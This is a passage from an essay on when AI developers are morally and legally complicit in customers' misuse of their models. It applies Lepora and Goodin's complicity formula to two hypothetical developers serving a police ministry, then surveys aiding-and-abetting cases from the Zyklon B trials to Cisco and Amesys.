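- **Contribution (CF)** depends partly on centrality, which is how essential the help was. Whoever smuggles a rifle past security to an assassin makes an essential contribution, whereas a back-up assassin who never fires is only potentially essential. Closeness to the harm, timing, reversibility and the helper's part in the planning also count, and Lepora and Goodin's précis *On complicity and compromise* (2017) mentions frequency too.
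- **Shared purpose (SP)** is how far the helper has the same aims as the wrongdoer. Sharing them makes the helper worse, but a helper who contributes knowingly and has no interest in the wrong is already complicit.

A developer's help presumably counts more toward complicity when nobody can undo it. For AI, whether it can be undone depends largely on whether the developer hosts the model or has handed over the weights.

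The term "pro tanto" (roughly, "so far as this goes") qualifies the whole calculation. Lepora and Goodin were thinking of aid workers who must supply a warlord to reach starving people. The workers are complicit in what the warlord does, but helping may still be the right decision.

The formula covers only accomplices. People who adopt a wrongful plan as their own and carry out part of it, like the lookout and the getaway driver in a bank robbery, are co-principals. Lepora and Goodin consider this worse than being an accomplice, other things being equal. In an example close to AI, the summary classes consultants as co-principals when they customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. A developer that customises a system for an abusive client may therefore be a co-principal, in which case the formula would not apply.

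### Two developers compared

Imagine two companies that sell to the police ministry. The general developer sells the same model to thousands of customers on standard terms. Newspapers have reported that the ministry jails protesters, but nobody at the company has checked who its customers are. The custom developer fine-tunes a model on messages the ministry supplies, and knows what the ministry will do with the results. Assume that it is an accomplice, though it takes no part in the searches or arrests. It mainly wants the fee, but it also hopes the programme will grow and bring in more work.

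The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are invented. Multiplying the three parts of responsibility is also an assumption, chosen because it makes RF zero whenever any part is zero.

| | General developer | Custom developer |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | 1 | 1 |
| Knowledge of contributing | 0.5 | 1 |
| Knowledge of the wrong | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Responsibility (RF) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Badness (BF) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
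| Contribution (CF) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Shared purpose (SP) | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Blameworthiness (CB)** | **0.048** | **0.684** |

For the general developer, the first term is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.048 and the second is zero, so the total is 0.048. For the custom developer, the first term is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 and the second is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the total is 0.684.

Suppose a human rights group sends the general developer proof of what the ministry is doing, and the company keeps serving the ministry. Its two knowledge scores rise to 1 and 0.9, its RF rises to 0.9, and its total becomes 0.144, three times the old figure, although the model, the ministry and the number of people in jail have not changed. The formula is useful here because whoever fills it in has to say which fact makes one developer worse than another and which new fact would change the verdict. The ranking is also fairly robust,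 because the custom developer scores at least as high on every line.

The ratio between the scores depends on the scale used, so it doesn't show that the custom developer is about 14 times as much to blame. A court also couldn't add the two scores and convert the total into shares of damages.

The formula itself also has a problem, because its second term omits badness. Someone who eagerly helps with a trivial parking fraud (BF of 0.01 and 1 for everything else) scores 1.01, while someone who knowingly makes an essential contribution to a massacre, without sharing the killers' aims, scores only 1. Multiplying the second term by BF as well would fix this, and the custom developer would then score 0.648, still far ahead. Lepora and Goodin offer the formula as a "decision heuristic", and it is safer to use as a checklist than as a measurement.

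### "The tool is neutral"

A general-purpose model's good uses don't excuse selling it when the developer knows the customer plans to do harm with it. A hardware shop sells hammers to everybody, but it still shouldn't sell one to a man who says he is about to attack his neighbour with it. If the developer has no reason to suspect the customer, it has a good argument that the sale wasn't wrong, because the model is as useful to a hospital as to a police ministry. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* points out that a researcher who improves a face-recognition algorithm can contribute to a later harm without deserving blame for it.

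AI models are also less neutral than hammers, because the developer influences how they respond to a harmful request or a vulnerable user. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, compares models' safety scores for emotional grooming and manipulation on a child-safety benchmark. Grok 4 scored 0 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored 90 percent. OpenAI's models went from 8 percent for GPT-4o to 90 percent for GPT-5.2, then down to 77 percent for GPT-5.4. Differences that large are hard to attribute to the nature of the technology. The high scores suggest that better behaviour was achievable, though a low score doesn't prove that a developer wanted bad behaviour.

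The custom developer can't use this defence, because the ministry paid it to make the tool better at finding protesters, even if the tool was neutral to begin with.

### "The choice was the deployer's"

Many people feel that a later free choice moves the blame to whoever made it. Kadish tested this feeling with two cases. In one, a father lends his car to a daredevil son who has never learned to drive, and the son kills someone. Most people would punish the father less than the son. The reason may be that the death was less likely when the father acted, since it still depended on the son driving recklessly.

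In the other case, a man drives over a mountain road in winter with bald tyres and bad brakes. A sudden rainstorm wets the road, the temperature drops, and he skids into a hitchhiker, who dies. This death also depended on several further events, but nobody blames the driver less because of them. Kadish concluded that people treat human choices as different from other events, for reasons that have little to do with probability. He did not find this distinction rationally convincing and suspected that it was a product of evolution, but he thought the law could not depart too far from it.

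Bazargan-Forward rejects the feeling. He imagines asking a friend to kill an enemy, with a 60 percent chance that the friend will do it, and then building a machine that has a 60 percent chance of killing the same enemy. If the enemy dies, he thinks the planner is liable on the same grounds in both cases. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, reaches a similar conclusion. In his example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead, so he tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Stringer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Omar will kill Mouzone in revenge, and Omar does. Blomberg thinks Stringer is as much to blame for the killing as if he had fired a gun with the same chance of success, and that Omar is fully to blame too.

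These cases are convincing, but in all of them the first person wants the victim to die, whereas a developer hardly ever wants its customer to do wrong. Blomberg accepts that someone who brings about another's wrong through recklessness or negligence is less than fully blameworthy. That reduction depends on the developer's state of mind, though, and would apply equally if its model had hurt people by malfunctioning. The deployer's freedom doesn't seem to reduce the developer's blame on its own. It matters more because it affects what the developer can reasonably expect. Most organisations don't jail protesters, so a developer can usually assume that a new customer won't, until it has a reason to think otherwise.

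Gardner gives another reason why developers may focus mainly on their own conduct. He thinks everyone has reason to prevent wrongs, whoever commits them, but people are usually better placed to prevent their own. How well placed they are to prevent someone else's depends on what they know and how they are connected to the wrongdoer. A developer that hosts the ministry's model and reviews flagged requests is very well placed to prevent the ministry's wrongs.

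### "Someone else would have built it"

The custom developer might excuse its work for the ministry by saying that a competitor may take the contract if it refuses. Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) is the classic discussion of such excuses. In its best-known example, 100 armed bandits each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. Next time, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

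Glover's example is a good answer to a developer who says its contribution was too small to matter. It is less useful against a developer whose competitor would have done the whole job, because refusing might then leave the protesters no better off.

Gardner replies that an arms dealer who says another dealer would have made the sale is trying to justify his own wrong by pointing to someone else's. Gardner accepts this justification only if the dealer sold the arms *in order to* prevent the other sale, whereas an ordinary arms dealer sells them for money. The justification also fails for the custom developer, because it took its contract for the fee.

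A developer that builds a dangerous model because it expects to be more careful than its rivals is in a better position. Hilbert cites a version of this argument from Anthropic, in which one developer pauses to add safeguards while others continue without strong ones. A sincere developer passes the part of Gardner's test that concerns reasons. But the amount of wrong on each side also matters, so the developer has to be right that it is preventing something worse, and companies have an obvious interest in believing that they are.

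People also tend to say "no difference" when they mean "a small difference". Suppose the ministry would jail 1,000 people with a working system and none without one, and there is a 90 percent chance that a rival would supply an equally good system. Refusing the contract would still prevent 100 jailings on average, and more if the rival would take longer or build something worse. Replaceability reduces the contribution factor in Lepora and Goodin's formula, because the help was less essential, but rarely to zero.

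### When some customer is certain to misuse the model

Even without the ministry, the general developer has a problem. Suppose it has 50,000 customers, and one in 10,000 will use the model to do something seriously wrong. The company has no reason to suspect any particular buyer, but it should expect about five abusive customers. If customers act independently, the chance of at least one is about 99.3 percent, so the company knows that it will almost certainly help somebody do wrong, though it doesn't know whom.

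Predictions of this kind exist for real services, and not only about malicious customers. Hilbert reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users active in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that is 630,000 people.

The English criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, whom Kadish quotes, thought it absurd to make people accomplices merely because they realise that some unknown person might use their help to commit a crime. For example, a man who hires out cars knows that a customer may drive drunk. Kadish agreed about the car hire, but thought the answer should change if the risk is large and unjustified enough, as when a police officer leaves a loaded gun in a schoolyard. He wrote that "People aren't all that unpredictable." The officer's inability to say which child will pick up the gun is no excuse, just as with the aggressive dog in the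 playground.

Leaving a gun in a schoolyard does no good, and nothing is lost by removing it. Rental cars, however, are useful, and their owner can't identify most of the customers who will drive drunk. Similarly, a developer doesn't act wrongly merely by selling a model that some customer is sure to misuse. It acts wrongly if the expected harm outweighs the benefits, or if it skips precautions that would prevent much of the harm with only a modest burden. Suppose that identity checks on buyers in a few sensitive fields would stop three of the five abusive customers. A developer that skips the checks bears some responsibility in those three cases, even though nobody could have named the customers in advance. The victims of the other two probably can't blame it.

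A developer should also make some effort to find out what its customers are doing. If it arranged its service so that complaints never reached anyone, it would be avoiding knowledge it ought to have. Once it learns that a particular customer is misusing the service, it can no longer say that the risk was only statistical, and it becomes much more complicit if it keeps serving that customer (in the scored example, the score rose from 0.048 to 0.144). A developer that publishes its model's weights can't cut anyone off later, so before release it should be surer that the benefits justify the misuse it expects.

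A developer that doesn't know about a particular misuse probably shouldn't be called "complicit" in it, though it may be at fault for running a risk, as a careless manufacturer is. It becomes an accomplice when it knows about the misuse, or deliberately avoids finding out, and keeps helping. Lepora and Goodin would use the word more broadly, to include helpers who should have known.

### Grading responsibility by intention

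Hilbert's paper, published in PNAS on 30 October 2026, proposes a single way to grade everyone involved with an AI system, whether or not anybody set out to do wrong. He starts from the fact that a human must choose a machine-learning system's objective before it can learn. Other people then add their own intentions at each later stage. Hilbert concludes that an AI output combines human intentions, which a court should trace back to the people who had them.

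| Stage | Who decides | What they decide | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Investor, developer | What the system should optimise for | Basic capabilities and known failure modes |
| Training | Developer | Data, design and feedback | The system's general tendencies |
| Deployment | Deployer, or a developer offering its own service | Purpose, audience, instructions and safeguards | Choice of use, warnings and promises |
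| Use | User | Prompts, including deliberate misuse | Instructions given and warnings ignored |
| Aftercare | User, operator | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Failure to act on signs of harm |

A party bears more responsibility the more specifically it intended the harmful output. Hilbert compares developers to makers of dice. Someone who makes a die with the same number on every face knows what it will show. Someone who makes a fair die chose the probabilities but not any particular roll, so their responsibility depends on which results were foreseeable. Hilbert grades both makers' responsibility on the criminal law scale, from purpose through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, and its developer chose how to weight them.

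The proposal is a good answer to a company that says "the AI did it", because it directs attention to the people who chose the objective, the data and the safeguards. It also sensibly distinguishes the custom developer, which trained its system for the ministry's task, from the general developer, which had no such specific aim.

However, Hilbert relies too heavily on warnings. He imagines a die that does damage if it shows the same number five times in a row, and suggests that a clear warning might move responsibility from the maker to the user. A warning can work if the user is careful and is the person at risk. But it doesn't protect the protesters, who never see it, and a malicious customer could use it to learn how to cause harm.

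The proposal is weakest on negligent harm, which is probably the more common kind. In the triage case, the developer intended to rank patients accurately and the hospital intended to save nurses' time. Neither had any intention about missing sepsis, so the specificity of their intentions can't show which was more at fault. Hilbert replies that negligent parties answer for what they should have known, and for harms of a foreseeable kind. That is reasonable, but "should have known" refers to a standard of care, and a party can fall below it by not thinking about the danger. A developer that never tested for sepsis might be just as much to blame as one that tested and hid the result, even though its state of mind was less specific.

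He could point out that burying the warning and cutting nurse review were deliberate decisions, but careful companies also make deliberate decisions. It matters whether these decisions were careless, and tracing them to a person does not show that.

Sometimes a failure does not result from anyone's decision. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, neither the company nor its contractor meant to leave the test environment connected to the internet. How to divide responsibility for that mistake depends on which of them should have checked the connection, not on what either intended.

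## Criminal and civil liability for supplying the means

If the police ministry uses a language model to help jail protesters, a prosecutor or the protesters may want to take the model's developer to court. They would probably rely on aiding and abetting, the legal form of complicity, which applies to crimes and, in many countries, to civil wrongs. It requires that the helper contributed enough to the wrong and had a guilty state of mind when helping.

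### How much help, and with what in mind

International criminal courts usually ask whether the help had a "substantial effect" on the crime. In *Furundžija* (1998), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) held that practical assistance, encouragement or moral support can be enough, even if the crime would have happened without it. The custom developer therefore couldn't defend itself by showing that the ministry would have found the protesters anyway, only more slowly. If a company sold a working tool and the wrongdoer used it to commit the wrong, the company's contribution is seldom hard to prove.

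A supplier's liability often depends on its state of mind. Suppose a developer builds a custom AI system for a ministry, knowing that the ministry will use it to jail peaceful protesters. The developer doesn't care whether they are jailed and only wants the fee. It is guilty if the law requires only knowledge, but it may be innocent if the law requires purpose, because it isn't trying to get anyone jailed.

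American judges have disagreed about whether knowingly supplying the means of a crime makes someone an accomplice. In *Peoni* (1938), Judge Learned Hand held that an accomplice must take part in the crime as something he wishes to bring about. Two years later, in *Backun*, another federal appeals court said that a man who sells a gun to a known would-be murderer could hardly excuse himself by saying that he charged full price. The US Supreme Court adopted Hand's wording, but in *Rosemond* (2014) it held that someone who actively participates in a crime with full knowledge of what it involves has the necessary intent. A footnote left open the case of a gun shop owner who sells to a criminal, "knowing but not caring" how the buyer will use the gun, and the custom developer is in almost exactly the same position.

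International law is divided in the same way. Under customary international law (rules that bind states because states follow them as law), helpers must know that their acts assist the crime, but need not want the crime to happen. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), is narrower. It covers a person who helps "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime", and it expressly includes supplying the means.

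Lawyers dispute how much narrower this is. On a strict reading, a merchant who sells only for profit is never an accomplice. In *Bemba and others* (2016), a case about bribed witnesses, ICC trial judges held that the helper must aim to make the offence easier, not merely know that the help will be useful. The helper only has to know that the offence itself will happen in the ordinary course of events. The custom developer might be liable even under this test, because it tuned its model to make protesters easier to find, but the general developer would not be.

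ICC prosecutors can also use article 25(3)(d), which covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a group's crime knowing what the group intends. The ICC tries only individuals, however, so prosecutors could charge a developer's executives but not the company.

### Poison gas and its ingredients

Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg firm that sold Zyklon B, a prussic acid gas for killing lice and other vermin. The firm was the exclusive agent east of the Elbe, and the manufacturer shipped the gas directly to customers. One customer was the SS, which used the gas to murder people at Auschwitz. In March 1946 a British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and the firm's senior technician, Joachim Drosihn, for supplying the gas while knowing how the SS would use it.

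The official law report, *The Zyklon B Case*, records that the judge advocate, the court's legal adviser, told the court it had to be sure that the gas had killed Allied nationals, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew its purpose. The prosecution didn't have to prove that the accused wanted anyone to die.

A former bookkeeper testified that he had read a travel report in which Tesch proposed killing Jews with the gas in an enclosed space, as was done with vermin, and agreed to train SS men to do it. A stenographer remembered Tesch, apparently in shock, telling her that the gas was being used on human beings. Tesch denied both accounts.

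There was no direct evidence of what Weinbacher knew. The judge advocate thought the prosecution's main strength was the general argument that competent businessmen would have noticed such large deliveries to Auschwitz. Weinbacher also earned a commission on profits, and Tesch said in a statement held by The National Archives that all incoming orders passed through Weinbacher, his deputy. Tesch's lawyer argued that the SS would have achieved its aims without his client, but the court convicted both men and sentenced them to death.

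Large deliveries don't necessarily show that a supplier knew how its product was being used. Weinbacher's lawyer argued that killing even a million people took so little gas, compared with killing insects, that nobody would have noticed it in the sales figures. Similarly, a ministry's searches for protesters may be a tiny part of a general AI developer's traffic, so total usage won't reveal them, and a court would need better evidence of what the company knew.

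Drosihn spent more than 150 days a year travelling, partly to inspect delousing chambers in concentration camps. He said he had told Tesch that he saw things there contrary to human dignity. The judge advocate said that Drosihn could not be guilty, whatever he knew, unless he could influence or prevent the supply of gas to Auschwitz. The court gave no reasons for acquitting him, but it probably did so because he lacked that power. An exhibition text from Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2017) also states that nobody could prove he had influenced sales. It adds that he had taught courses for the SS, which he denied at trial, and that he later returned to the firm as a partner.

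Drosihn's acquittal protects fewer AI engineers than one might expect, because the charge concerned only the supply of gas. An engineer who learns what the sales team has agreed with the ministry, but can't stop it, resembles Drosihn. An engineer who fine-tunes the model on the ministry's messages is contributing through that work, even if she has no say over the contract.

In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted executives of the chemical company IG Farben of charges over the same gas, Zyklon B, though it convicted several Farben executives of other crimes, including the use of slave labour. Farben owned 42.5 percent of Degesch, the firm that controlled the gas, and some Farben executives sat on Degesch's supervisory committee. The tribunal accepted that the SS had used the gas for mass murder, but found no adequate proof that the executives knew this or had much influence over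 how Degesch was run. It held that large shipments to the camps did not prove knowledge, because crowded and unsanitary camps had a real need for insecticide. Both courts required knowledge, but Tesch's court had witnesses to support the inference from deliveries, at least against Tesch himself, while the Farben tribunal had none that it found persuasive.

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Saddam Hussein's government more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. Textile makers use this chemical in dyeing, but it can be turned into mustard gas in one step, and Iraq dropped mustard gas on Iranians and on its own Kurdish population. In 2005, a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The appeal court raised this to 17 years in 2007, and the Dutch Supreme Court later cut the sentence by six months because the case had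 lasted so long.

Dutch law allowed a conviction on "conditional intent", which means knowingly accepting a considerable chance that something will happen. The appeal court found that Van Anraat knew the chemical was going into mustard gas and that Iraq would use the gas. But both lower courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution hadn't proved that he knew of any intent to destroy the Kurds as a group. A supplier can therefore be an accomplice to one crime but not to a more serious one that its customer committed with the same goods.

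Kurdish victims brought a civil suit against Alcolac, an American manufacturer, alleging that its thiodiglycol had also reached Iraq. In *Aziz v. Alcolac* (2011), a federal appeals court held that liability required purpose, not just knowledge, and dismissed the case because the complaint contained no facts to support a finding of purpose. The comparison with Van Anraat is imperfect because he had a full criminal trial and Alcolac never went to trial. Still, the different standards seem to explain much of the difference in outcome.

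### Customers who also do lawful things

Some customers have both legitimate and wrongful activities. The SS gassed people at Auschwitz and also deloused clothing there, and a police ministry that jails protesters probably catches murderers too. International judges argued about such customers in three appeals decided within a year.

Momčilo Perišić, chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, sent weapons and officers to the Bosnian Serb army, which was fighting a war and also committed atrocities in Sarajevo and Srebrenica. The ICTY's trial judges sentenced him to 27 years in prison, but its appeals chamber acquitted him in February 2013. The chamber held that knowing the army committed crimes was not enough to convict someone who helped from a distance. The aid had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes, and Perišić's could have been meant for the general war effort.

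The Special Court for Sierra Leone refused to follow *Perišić* in September 2013. Charles Taylor, while president of Liberia, had supplied arms and other support to rebels who murdered, raped and mutilated civilians. The appeals judges held that he was liable if he knew his help would assist the rebels' crimes and it had a substantial effect on them. They rejected specific direction as an extra element and upheld his 50-year sentence. In January 2014, in *Šainović*, a differently composed ICTY appeals chamber also rejected the *Perišić* approach and confirmed that knowledge is enough. Perišić's acquittal stood because the tribunal declined to reopen it.

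Given the later decisions, knowledge is the better statement of the customary law standard. But *Perišić* was a response to a real problem: if knowledge were enough, almost anybody who trades with an army at war could look like an accomplice. The "substantial effect" requirement can solve most of this problem. A developer contributes very little to the jailings if the ministry uses its general chatbot to draft payroll letters, even if the developer knows about the jailings, but it contributes a great deal if the ministry uses the chatbot to pick organisers out of private messages.

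### Services open to everybody

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a US antiterrorism statute that expressly allows claims for aiding and abetting. The relatives alleged that the companies knew Islamic State used their platforms to recruit and raise money, but did too little to stop it.

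The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that a defendant must have "consciously and culpably" participated in the wrong so as to help it succeed. The platforms had given Islamic State the same service as everybody else, their recommendation algorithms had treated its videos like any others, and the plaintiffs mostly complained that the platforms had failed to remove the group. The Court also treated help and knowledge as partly interchangeable, so plaintiffs need less additional proof of culpability when a defendant's help was very direct and extensive. It left room for claims against companies that provide a routine service in an unusual way, or that sell especially dangerous goods.

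In *Direct Sales* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that posted morphine to a doctor in a small South Carolina town. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By late 1939 this one was buying at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, which was at least 300 times as much morphine over a year. The Court distinguished an earlier case about people who sold sugar to bootleggers, because the law restricted morphine while anyone could buy sugar. Most uses of a language model are more like sugar, but selling a model without safeguards to someone who wants to break into computer networks is more like selling morphine.

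The Court considered aiding and abetting again in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico alleged that American gun makers kept supplying the market even though they knew some dealers were selling to traffickers. The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies, because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that they had helped with, and being indifferent to such sales does not amount to participating in them. This reasoning mostly protects the general developer that expects five abusive customers among 50,000. Whether or not it is morally responsible, it isn't aiding and abetting under American federal law merely because it expects some abuse.

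*Taamneh* might not protect an AI developer as fully as it protected Twitter. Islamic State wrote its own posts, whereas a language model composes the answer. The developer has also trained the model to refuse some requests, so it can't easily claim to treat all content alike. But the developer usually knows nothing about any individual request. *Taamneh* probably protects the developer of a general-purpose model until the developer learns what a particular customer is doing. After that, the case offers less protection, but still some, since Twitter also knew in general terms that terrorists had accounts.

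### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The allegations in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) are much closer to the case of the custom developer. Oyez's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* lists the plaintiffs as thirteen Chinese nationals and one American. They belong to the religious movement Falun Gong or have relatives who do. They allege that the Chinese Communist Party wanted a surveillance system called the Golden Shield to find Falun Gong followers online, but that Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it. They say Cisco won contracts after promising in its Chinese marketing to tailor its technology to the party's aims, including the campaign against Falun Gong.

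Cisco's engineers then allegedly created software that analysed patterns in Falun Gong internet traffic to identify individual users. They continued to support and expand the system from California, and the company later added video surveillance that worked with facial recognition. The plaintiffs say that officials used information the system collected to arrest and torture them. No court has tested these claims, because Cisco moved to dismiss the case before trial, and judges assume at that stage that the complaint is true.

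The plaintiffs relied on two statutes. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 gives federal courts jurisdiction when a foreigner sues over a tort that violates international law. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 allows a claim against an individual who "subjects" someone to torture. On 23 June 2026 the Court ruled against them on both:

- By six votes to three, it held that judges may not create new rights to sue under the 1789 statute. Creating them is a job for Congress, and suits about foreign governments' abuses can damage foreign relations. Since the plaintiffs had no claim of this kind for the abuses themselves, they had none for helping with them.
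- By eight votes to one, it held that the 1991 statute does not cover aiding and abetting. The statute never mentions it, and "subjects" implies a causal connection between torturer and victim, whereas a helper may be several steps removed.

The ruling is about who may sue. The majority did not decide that a company may lawfully build a tailored surveillance system for a government that tortures people, and it did not consider what Cisco knew or intended. Before the Court, Cisco did not dispute that international law recognises liability for aiding and abetting these abuses. The majority remarked that the political branches or other international actors might provide redress. *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (Livshiz, Harkness and George, 2026) lists what victims can still try in the United States, including claims under state tort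 law, foreign law and a federal statute on trafficking and forced labour. The trafficking statute expressly covers aiding and abetting, but it would be little help to someone whose complaint is torture.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, and Justices Kagan and Jackson joined most of her opinion. She accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* (2004) without admitting it. That decision had let judges recognise a few new claims with great caution. She would have weighed foreign policy case by case. Here the US government had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong many times, so she reasoned that a suit against an American company would hardly have changed relations with China. She also saw no flood of litigation, as plaintiffs had brought only about 300 suits under the statute in its history up to 2022.

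She dissented alone on the torture statute, arguing that a company that sets up a torture chamber with all the necessary tools does "subject" people to torture, even if somebody else uses the tools. Her argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks suppliers are too remote to be blamed, but it did not persuade even Kagan and Jackson as a reading of the word "subject" in that statute.

### The French investigation of Amesys and Nexa

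In France, prosecutors and investigating judges can pursue a supplier for complicity in torture committed abroad. In 2021 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal matters, ruled on payments by the cement company Lafarge to armed groups in Syria, including Islamic State. It held that a company can be complicit in crimes against humanity without sharing the criminals' aims, if it knows that they are committing or about to commit such crimes and its help makes them easier. The complicity investigation is still open, according to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2026), which has already ruled on a separate charge of financing terrorism.

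Amesys, a French company, contracted in 2007 to sell Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya a system for intercepting and analysing communications. Two human rights organisations, including FIDH, filed a complaint in 2011. According to FIDH, Libyan agents identified victims through their electronic messages, then arrested and tortured them. One victim says interrogators questioned him about messages he had exchanged before his arrest at the end of 2009, more than a year before the uprising against Gaddafi.

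The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amesys lawsuit re Libya* records that Amesys replied that the equipment could not monitor telephone lines, that it had acted lawfully, and that it signed the contract during a diplomatic rapprochement, when Libya had said it wanted to fight terrorism. The last point could matter, because a seller who reasonably believed that the police would use its system against terrorists lacks knowledge of the torture, at least at first.

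According to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*, the Paris prosecutor opposed an investigation of Amesys in 2012, but an investigating judge opened one anyway. In 2021 judges charged the company, two executives and two employees with complicity in torture, which in French procedure places a suspect under formal investigation but does not yet send anyone to trial. In November 2022 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the charges against the company and the executives and dropped those against the employees. This resembles Tesch's trial, in which the people who ran the business were held responsible for its sales and the technician was not, although the French court may have had other reasons. FIDH welcomed the ruling as proof that surveillance companies can no longer hide behind alleged ignorance, but that overstates a decision to let an investigation continue.

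TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* (2026) lists as completed an investigation of "French economic actors" for alleged complicity in torture in Libya, evidently the Amesys investigation. The judges must then either order a trial or dismiss the case. Neither decision had become public by early December 2026, so fifteen years after the complaint there is still no finding on what Amesys knew.

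The related company Nexa Technologies sold surveillance technology to Egypt in 2014, and judges charged it and its staff with complicity in torture and enforced disappearances. Those charges were later dismissed (TRIAL International, 2023). The investigation continued, and TRIAL International (2024) noted that a key witness had since given evidence.

### From a general model to continuing support

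These cases suggest, roughly, that an AI developer is least likely to be liable if it sells a general-purpose model to everybody, more likely if it customises a system for a particular client, and most likely if it keeps supporting a client after learning of the client's abuses.

| What the developer does | Closest cases | Its likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a general-purpose model on the same terms to all | *Taamneh*; *Smith & Wesson*; IG Farben on the gas charge | Not an accomplice while it knows only that some customers will misuse the model |
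| Customises a system for one client | Cisco and Amesys, if the allegations are true | An accomplice if it knew of the client's wrongful plans, and the specification may prove that it did |
| Keeps supplying or supporting a client after learning of serious abuse | Tesch; Van Anraat; Taylor; Cisco's later support, if the allegations are true | An accomplice under a knowledge test if the help is substantial; *Perišić* and a strict purpose test point the other way |

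A developer can incur the most serious liability without customising anything. Van Anraat sold an ordinary industrial chemical and Tesch sold a pesticide, and they were convicted mainly because they knew how their products would be used. If the general developer continues to process the ministry's searches after getting proof of the jailings, its standard terms won't help it much under customary law. It would still have an argument in an American court, where *Taamneh* requires something closer to conscious participation.

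Customising a system can be entirely innocent, as when a developer tunes a triage model for a hospital. It matters to liability because it makes the developer's help more substantial and because the client has to explain what it wants. A developer contracted to build software that recognises Falun Gong followers can't plausibly claim it thought the software was for ordinary policing. Where the law requires purpose, customisation is also the best evidence available, since a company that has spent months making a wrong easier to commit will struggle to show that this was no part of its aim.

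The law of aiding and abetting also treats hosted and downloadable models differently, because the helper must have the guilty knowledge at the time it helps. A developer that hosts its model helps each time it serves a request, so once it learns about the ministry it has to stop or risk becoming an accomplice. A developer that published its weights last year and learns about the ministry today gave all its help in ignorance. It becomes an accomplice only if it does something more, such as answering the ministry's technical questions. Under this doctrine alone, a developer that gave up its power to stop the abuse is safer from liability than one that kept it, which isn't obviously desirable.

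## Liability of advisers when someone else decides

Many AI systems only make recommendations, and a person decides whether to follow them. For example, a triage model ranks patients, but a nurse chooses whom to call first. If the choice turns out badly, the developer can argue that it only gave advice. Lawyers, valuers, accountants and military staff officers have made the same argument, and courts have had to decide when it is a good defence.

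Two kinds of advice influence the nurse's choice: the developer's description to the hospital of how well the model works, and the model's ranking of patients by apparent urgency. The developer is an ordinary adviser when it describes the model, because its staff decide what to tell a particular client. The model's ranking also serves as advice, but nobody at the developer knows of the patient being ranked. Cases about human advisers therefore apply closely to the developer's description but less closely to the model's ranking.

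In civil cases, courts can attribute a model's advice to the company that offers it to the public. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline, as the chatbot's deployer, liable for negligent misrepresentation after the chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. Criminal courts need a person with a guilty mind, so it is harder to hold anyone liable as the adviser when the advice came from a model.

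### Drafting criminal orders

In the Justice Trial of 1947, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried German judges, prosecutors and justice ministry officials. Fourteen defendants stood trial to the end, and the tribunal convicted ten of them, according to the case summary on Legal Tools. In its judgment, printed in the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Trials of War Criminals Before the Nuernberg Military Tribunals* (1951), the tribunal held that helping to enact and enforce criminal decrees could be complicity in crime.

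Lawyers often name the case after Josef Altstötter, who ran the ministry's civil law division. He is a poor example of a guilty adviser, because the tribunal acquitted him of war crimes and crimes against humanity and convicted him only of belonging to the SS while knowing of its crimes.

Franz Schlegelberger, the acting minister, is a better example. In April 1941, after learning that Hitler wanted harsher criminal law for Poles and probably Jews, he sent the Reich Chancellery a draft ordinance. An extract from the judgment, published on the German history education site Lernen aus der Geschichte, describes the draft as the basis of the December 1941 law against Poles and Jews. Other people then applied that law, including a court that sentenced Sofie Kaminska, a Polish farm worker, to death after she slapped a German soldier and threw a stone that missed him.

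Schlegelberger said he had stayed in office because a worse man would have replaced him. The tribunal agreed that his successor was worse, but rejected the defence because Schlegelberger had kept the ministry in Hitler's favour by making it an instrument of the same persecution. The tribunal sentenced him to life in prison.

However, Schlegelberger was only partly an adviser, since he ran a ministry and signed decrees. Rudolf Lehmann comes closer. He was the chief lawyer of the German armed forces' high command and had no troops to command. In the US Military Tribunal Nuremberg's *High Command Trial* (1948), the judges went through a series of orders and asked what he had contributed to each:

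| Order | What it provided | What Lehmann did | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissar Order | Troops were to kill captured Soviet political officers | Made an immaterial change to the wording | No criminal connection |
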